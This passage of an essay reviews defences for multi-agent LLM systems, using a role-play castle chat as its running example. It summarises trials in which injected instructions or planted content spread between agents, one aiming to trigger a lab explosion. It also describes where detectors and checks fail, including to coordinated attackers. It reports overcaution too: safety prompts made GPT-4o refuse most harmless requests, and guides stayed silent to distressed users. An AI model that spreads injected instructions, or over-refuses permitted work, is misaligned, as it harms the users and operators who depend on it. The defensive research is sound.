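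Abstention can also increase the risk of a harmful answer if the router then offers the turn to another character. Suppose each of three characters has an independent 20% chance of answering the question about the curator, and otherwise abstains. If the router keeps offering the turn until someone takes it, the chance of a harmful answer is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the characters refused instead of abstaining, the first refusal would use up the turn, and the chance would be 20%. The router could avoid the extra risk by returning the turn to the user once one agent has judged a message unsafe. Wei and colleagues' rule of waiting for a human is similar, but applies only when no character wants to speak.

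Silence can be the wrong response to a user in distress. If the user reacts to the villain's insult by writing that nobody would miss them, a guide trained to avoid dangerous subjects might say nothing. A rule that characters must answer when addressed wouldn't help, because the user hasn't named anyone, and Nama and colleagues' models missed many turns of this kind. A router could require at least one character to answer every message from the user while still letting characters ignore one another. That would guarantee an answer, but not a good one. Replika, for example, tended to mirror what users wrote about self-harm. The router should at least choose a character other than the villain.

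Sometimes every agent will stay silent. Most of the researchers' solutions then make one of them speak, either the previous speaker, the least reluctant character or an agent whose motivation has risen over time. After unsafe content, any of these could undo a correct decision to abstain. Waiting for a human is safer, and it causes little delay in the castle, where the user is there to continue. A team of agents working overnight could wait for hours, so its software would need to notify someone after a set time.

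Finally, the transcript doesn't show why an agent stayed silent. Khan and colleagues complain that silence from the simpler agent "produces no decision trace", which makes its mistakes hard to diagnose. But their own example includes a reason for one silent turn, which was that nothing had cued the agent to speak. Developers can evidently prompt an agent for a reason and store it, though the reason a model gives isn't always what produced its choice.

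Where the software stores an agent's reason for staying silent can affect what the agent says later. In Nonomura and Mori's game, an agent that doesn't get the turn saves its private thought in a short-term memory, which it reads again when it next speaks. With this design, a guide that drafted a furious answer to the villain but stayed silent would still have that answer in its context. The other characters wouldn't see it, but the guide might be ruder on its next turn. Storing the reason in a log that no agent reads would avoid this, and the operator could also use the log to see which message had made the guide fall silent.

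## Trials of safeguards placed between agents

When the guide stays silent, the historian can still read the villain's message in the transcript. An operator can also prepare agents for bad messages, check each message in transit, cut off an agent that seems compromised, or limit the actions a message can trigger. Most trials of these safeguards have used teams of agents doing research or answering quiz questions, so their results apply only indirectly to characters in a story.

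### False memories as a vaccine

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A manager assigned the work, five specialists did jobs such as reviewing literature and analysing data, and a technician wrote code for the laboratory's robot. After the team had started a legitimate project, the researchers sent one specialist an instruction meant to trick the team into causing an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, whose authority would have helped it spread, or to the technician, who would probably have carried it out without passing it on.

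The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard, each in a passive and an active version. The first was a safety instruction that told every agent to beware of suspicious messages. The active version also told agents to work against the spread of such messages. The second, called a vaccine, was a false memory of refusing a malicious request, placed at the start of the agent's history. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. None of the remembered requests involved explosions. One asked for the laboratory's microscope to be sent to a certain address.

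The researchers tested each safeguard against 12 malicious instructions, running each instruction three times on each of five OpenAI models, for a total of 180 runs per safeguard. In a second experiment, they measured cooperation by sending agents odd but harmless instructions and counting how many the agents followed.

| Safeguard | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd instructions followed |
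|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine reduced explosions from 42 to 18, and the active instruction reduced them to 22. That difference could easily be chance, so the better reason to prefer the vaccine is that it did not measurably reduce cooperation. According to the paper's abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration, but in these results only the instructions did. Perhaps an example teaches an agent what a bad request looks like, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

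The averages combine very different results from different models. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it followed only 26% of harmless requests with one and 17% with the other, down from 92%. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion on that model and left cooperation at 92%. On GPT-4o mini, however, the passive vaccine had no effect, and half the runs still ended in an explosion. The active vaccine cut that to 14%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both instructions seem to have reduced safety, with safe runs falling from 86% to 72% and 67%, though each of these figures comes from only 36 runs.

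A vaccine can help even when it fails to protect the first agent. In one published run with active vaccines, the first specialist fell for the instruction, but its message made the others suspicious. They refused and warned the rest of the team.

All five models date from 2024. The closest evidence on a newer model is the test of a warning paragraph on Claude Haiku 4.5. The paragraph was in effect an active instruction, but the test didn't measure how much it interfered with legitimate requests, where the instructions did worst in the study by Peigné and colleagues. That study also tested only one kind of sabotage, with fixed, fairly simple attacks. Its cooperation test measures whether an agent follows an odd request, but not whether the team still does good chemistry.

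### Checks at every boundary

Unlike a vaccine, which changes how an agent responds to a message, a boundary check can stop the message from arriving. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested such checks on a chain of four agents called the planner, executor, specialist and validator. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, with separate instructions and contexts. Wang planted content such as preferences, false facts and changed instructions only at the planner, and ran the chain 100 times under each of three regimes.

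| Regime | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated | Average number of contaminated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75% | 78% | 39% | 2.34 |
| Comparison with reference outputs | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Anomaly detection | 4% | 60% | 0% | 0.72 |

Wang reports contamination at each stage only for the runs without checks. The planner's output was contaminated in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. Contamination appeared somewhere in 78 runs, so in 38 of them the planner's output looked clean and a later agent's did not. A filter on the planner's messages would have had nothing to flag in those 38 runs. The planted content could also have travelled through tool results or the shared list of tools. The model that scored the outputs may have wrongly marked some as contaminated, which is hard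 to rule out because the experiment had no chain without planted content for comparison.

The totals for the checked runs suggest that one check wouldn't have been enough. With reference outputs, 60 runs contained 74 contaminated agents, and the last agent was always clean. At least seven runs must therefore have had a second contaminated agent despite the check between the two. Later checks caught the remaining contamination before it reached the last agent.

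The check achieved that perfect result by comparing outputs with known good ones produced before the planted content entered, and Wang presents the result as an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. In a chat, nobody has a stock of correct replies for the guide to give, because the user is making up the scene. The safeguards' effect on performance is also uncertain. Wang withdrew the figures on how well agents still did their jobs because the underlying records were missing, and gives only rough estimates of the delay, about 15% for the reference check and 5% for anomaly detection.

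A more practical check is to have a model examine a reply in a separate call that doesn't include the contaminated context. In a test on eight models, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Asking the model to check itself within the same conversation was much less reliable. It made no difference on GPT-4o mini, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the number of contaminated replies rose from 14 to 16 out of 20, which may be chance. Wang didn't try the separate call in the four-agent chain.

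Elaborate checks didn't always work better than simple ones. In another test on GPT-4o mini, a pattern-matching filter, a rule ranking system instructions above tool results, and the reference check each left 25 of 100 replies contaminated. The 100 runs used only four scenarios, so all three may have failed in every run of the same scenario.

Pattern matching can also flag a reply that mentions a falsehood only to correct it. When Wang used keywords to look for planted falsehoods, they wrongly flagged 83% of the replies that a judging model considered clean. For example, a reply that says the capital of France is Paris and not Lyon still contains the word "Lyon". In the castle, a keyword filter could block the guide's objection to the villain's threat.

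Wang planted four types of content in conversations with three models and tested for it over 20 turns. In three of the 12 combinations of content and model, the content had no effect at first but appeared in all five runs by turn 20. An operator who checks only the reply that follows a suspicious message could miss this delayed effect.

### Detectors that read the whole message graph

A boundary check judges one message or reply, while a message-graph detector examines the whole team as a network, with agents as points and their messages as links. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that runs after every round of discussion. It converts each agent's words, and the messages between agents, into numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours and estimates the probability that the agent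 is compromised. The software cuts a flagged agent's outgoing links, so the other agents don't receive its messages in the next round.

In many of the tests, a few agents had instructions to argue for wrong answers to quiz questions. The researchers measured the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers, so honest mistakes counted too. In teams running DeepSeek-V3, this share started at about 24%. After three rounds without the detector, it was 55% in a chain and 76% in a randomly connected group. With the detector, it was 31% and 32%. But when the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with the detector than without it in all four topologies.

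*INFA-Guard* (2026) compares several safeguards on the same attacks. Its own safeguard, also called INFA-Guard, tries to distinguish the original attackers from agents they have persuaded. It replaces the attackers with copies of a trustworthy agent and has a model clean up the persuaded agents' replies. The paper also tests two simpler safeguards, Challenger and Inspector, which *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes. Challenger tells agents to question one another's output, and Inspector adds an agent that reads and corrects messages before they are passed on.

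| Share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds | Misleading arguments, GPT-4o mini | Misleading arguments, Qwen3 | False memories, GPT-4o mini | False memories, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 59.3% | 79.3% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 72.8% | 28.0% | 54.3% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 76.3% | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 26.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
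| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Of these safeguards, Inspector is the closest to a check before delivery. Against misleading arguments, it worked nearly as well as the best detector on GPT-4o mini and hardly at all on Qwen3. If the inspector ran on the same model as the team, the attackers' arguments may have misled it as easily as they misled the other agents. An operator should therefore test a checking model on the kind of messages it will judge, and probably shouldn't use the model that plays the characters.

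INFA-Guard's developers ran this comparison themselves, and their detector must be trained on labelled examples of attacks. Their results for G-Safeguard are close to the original ones, though, which showed a fall from 54% to 29% in a similar test on GPT-4o mini. They report that INFA-Guard makes the models read about 7% more text and write about 9% more. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes another detector, tested on much the same quiz questions, tool attacks and false memories. Good results from several such papers are therefore repeated evidence about one family of attacks, which does not include insults.

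Cutting off an agent is a drastic response to a false alarm. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that G-Safeguard flagged 20% to 26% of innocent agents when teams worked in rounds, and 45% to 50% when agents worked at their own pace. If the castle had two innocent characters, a detector with a 20% false alarm rate and independent errors would silence at least one of them in 36% of rounds (1 − 0.8²).

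Even when a safeguard correctly flags an agent, isolating that agent can keep the team from finishing its task. In a team of five specialists who each did one step of a research question, Xu and colleagues report that isolating agents reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 68%. They counted a task as complete if the team produced any answer, even a wrong one. Their own system, AcMAS, keeps the agent in the team and reads its activations, the internal numbers a model computes while writing, then pushes unusual ones back towards normal. With AcMAS, the team completed 96% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 15% for G-Safeguard.

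When the researchers made AcMAS isolate agents as well, completion fell to 68% and attacks succeeded 15% of the time, exactly the same as with G-Safeguard. This is odd because the two detectors differ so much in accuracy. AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model from another company can't use it.

Most of these results come from attacks by people who don't know about the defence. Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, and the tests of G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard, the vaccines and the four-agent chain used fixed attacks. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) is an exception because it tested attacks designed with knowledge of the system. Its detector, which scores agents and flags those that deviate from the majority, still identified the malicious agents in 81% to 82%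 of cases on average, and the team of agents answered correctly 71% to 92% of the time.

A majority is a weak standard in a small group, though. If the villain and the historian both repeat the false complaint about the curator, the guide is the one who deviates from the majority. *GroupGuard* (2026) points out that most defences target individual agents and don't account for coordinated groups.

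### Labels that limit what a message can trigger

An operator could let a message through but restrict what agents can do because of it. Suppose the historian repeats a stranger's tip from a web page. The software would label the historian's message "from a web page", and the guide could mention the tip but would need the user's approval to send an email based on it. Because the software enforces this limit, it holds even if the guide is fooled. Lee and Tiwari found that a label that only names the author gives much less protection.

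*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for a secure system, including visible sources and control over who may write to memory. It proposes ways to evaluate these requirements but doesn't test a system that meets them. Wang's reference check also flags tools from untrusted sources, but the results don't show how much this flagging contributed. Neither paper measures how much limiting actions reduces harm or how often it blocks legitimate work.

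Some studies that Lin and colleagues review show why a label has to survive summarising. In one, an agent's stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. In another, agents had learned new skills from harmful ones. Deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more. Software that stores only the immediate author of each item couldn't find those derived items.

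The simplest rule would give each message the label of the least trusted text its author had read. But in a chat with a shared transcript, one quotation from a web page would give almost every later message the web page's label, and the guide would need approval for every email. Asking agents which sources they used would produce fewer low-trust labels, but an agent that has accepted a planted instruction might leave out the source that matters. Labels are therefore more useful when each agent reads less.

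### A design for the castle chat

The following design is an untested illustration based on this evidence. Its example is the message in which the villain gave the curator's address and asked what time she walks home.

The software holds the villain's message before anyone sees it and records who wrote it and what the villain had read. A checking model gets the message and a description of the scene in one call. A second call gets the earlier messages as quoted material, to catch an address assembled from harmless pieces. The calls are separate so that hostile or planted text in the transcript can't influence the first check. If either check finds a problem, the software neither delivers the message nor stores it where a character could read it.

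Suppose both checks miss the problem and the router picks the guide to reply. If the guide abstains and signals that the message is unsafe, the software logs the guide's reason where the characters can't see it, hides the villain's message from the other characters and sends that message back for another check. The router returns the turn to the user with a short notice, so the historian never gets the question.

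| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record author and source | A stranger's words pass for a character's advice | Plain labels did little; the studies reviewed by Lin and colleagues support tracing derived text | More storage, and a record that may itself be private |
| Check before delivery and before storage | A bad message reaches the next agent | Wang's checks cut final contamination from 75% to 0–4%; a check without references removed a median of 36.5% on single models | No word-by-word display, and some harmless lines held |
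| Summarise only checked text, then check the summary | The summary keeps a hostile mood | Cleaning messages before storage nearly removed the effect of a hostile agent on GPT-4o mini | Lost plot points if the check is too strict |
| Limit who reads | One message reaches everyone | More agents gave wrong answers in densely connected teams running DeepSeek-V3 | Characters miss jokes and warnings |
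| Let an agent abstain and record why | An agent has to answer something it judges unsafe | No trial with unsafe messages; trained agents often missed turns they should have taken | Unanswered users |
| Never pass an abstained request on unchecked | Another character answers it | Probability calculation only | The scene stops for a moment |
| Cap turns between characters | Repeated exposure without the user | In a team of 20, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found attack success of 7% after one round and 26% after three | Long exchanges end early |
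| Alert a person | A case the software can't settle | No measured effect in these trials | Waiting, wages and loss of privacy |

The checks deserve priority because they have the best evidence, although their strongest results come from a setting with reference outputs. Vaccinating every character is easy to add, but Peigné and colleagues tested vaccines against malicious instructions, not against a hostile tone. The rule about abstained requests has little direct evidence, but it adds little overhead because it applies only when an agent has already judged a message unsafe.

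The cap should count only turns that characters take without the user, and three would be a reasonable start for this cast. A cap of three prevents characters from answering one another's insults for 40 turns while the user is away, though it still lets every character read an insult once.

Alerts should require stronger evidence than the other steps. Suppose a chat has 40 messages, each followed by a new summary, and the software checks both, making 80 checks. If one check in 100 gives a false alarm, each chat will produce 0.8 false alarms on average. A service with 10,000 such chats a day would have 8,000 false alarms a day, far too many to send to people. The software could send an alert only when a second check agrees or when an agent is about to use a tool such as email. If the second check wrongly agreed one time in ten, 800 false alarms a day would remain.

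Delay is easier to control. If a message check takes half a second, checking three replies in a row adds a second and a half. The summary check can run while the user is reading, as long as it finishes before the next character's turn. Users would notice the loss of word-by-word display more, because the software can't show a line until it has checked all of it.

### Villains who are supposed to be threatening

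These safeguards could ruin the story. A user who opens a chat with a villain wants some menace, and a toxicity threshold is a poor way to decide how much to allow. "I shall throw you to the rats, historian" would probably get a higher toxicity score than a calm sentence giving the curator's address, even though only the address is dangerous.

The checking model should therefore judge what a line could do outside the story. It would pass a threat by one character against another, but stop a real person's address, usable instructions for causing harm, or a request to send an actual email, whichever character wrote it. A fictional setting can't exempt these, because a user can easily ask for them in character. Insults to the user are harder to judge. The user could choose at the start how cruel the villain may be, and the software could lower that level if the user seems upset.

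Delivery and storage can also follow different rules. The user could read the villain's insult in full while the other characters read only "The villain mocks the visitor, in character". This summary would show the guide who had insulted whom, which the line "tempers are high" didn't, without giving it an insult to imitate. But the guide couldn't answer a clever insult with a better one, and none of these trials measured how much less lively the conversation would be.

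Some safeguards are poorly suited to fiction. Stories often include odd but harmless requests, such as asking the guide to guard a cursed sword, and general safety instructions made one version of GPT-4o refuse most requests of this kind. A detector that looks for unusual agents would tend to flag the villain, who is meant to differ from the others. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) lists avoiding uniform behaviour among the goals of a defence, which matters more for a cast of characters than for a team of quiz solvers. AcMAS can adapt to a new setting from 50 to 100 harmless examples, so an operator with access to the model's internals could perhaps record the villain acting in character and treat that as normal.

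Before release, the operator could run the same scenes with and without the checks and ask readers to mark the dangerous lines that got through and the good lines that the checks removed. Both counts are needed because checks that made the castle's villain polite and harmless would do very well on the first.
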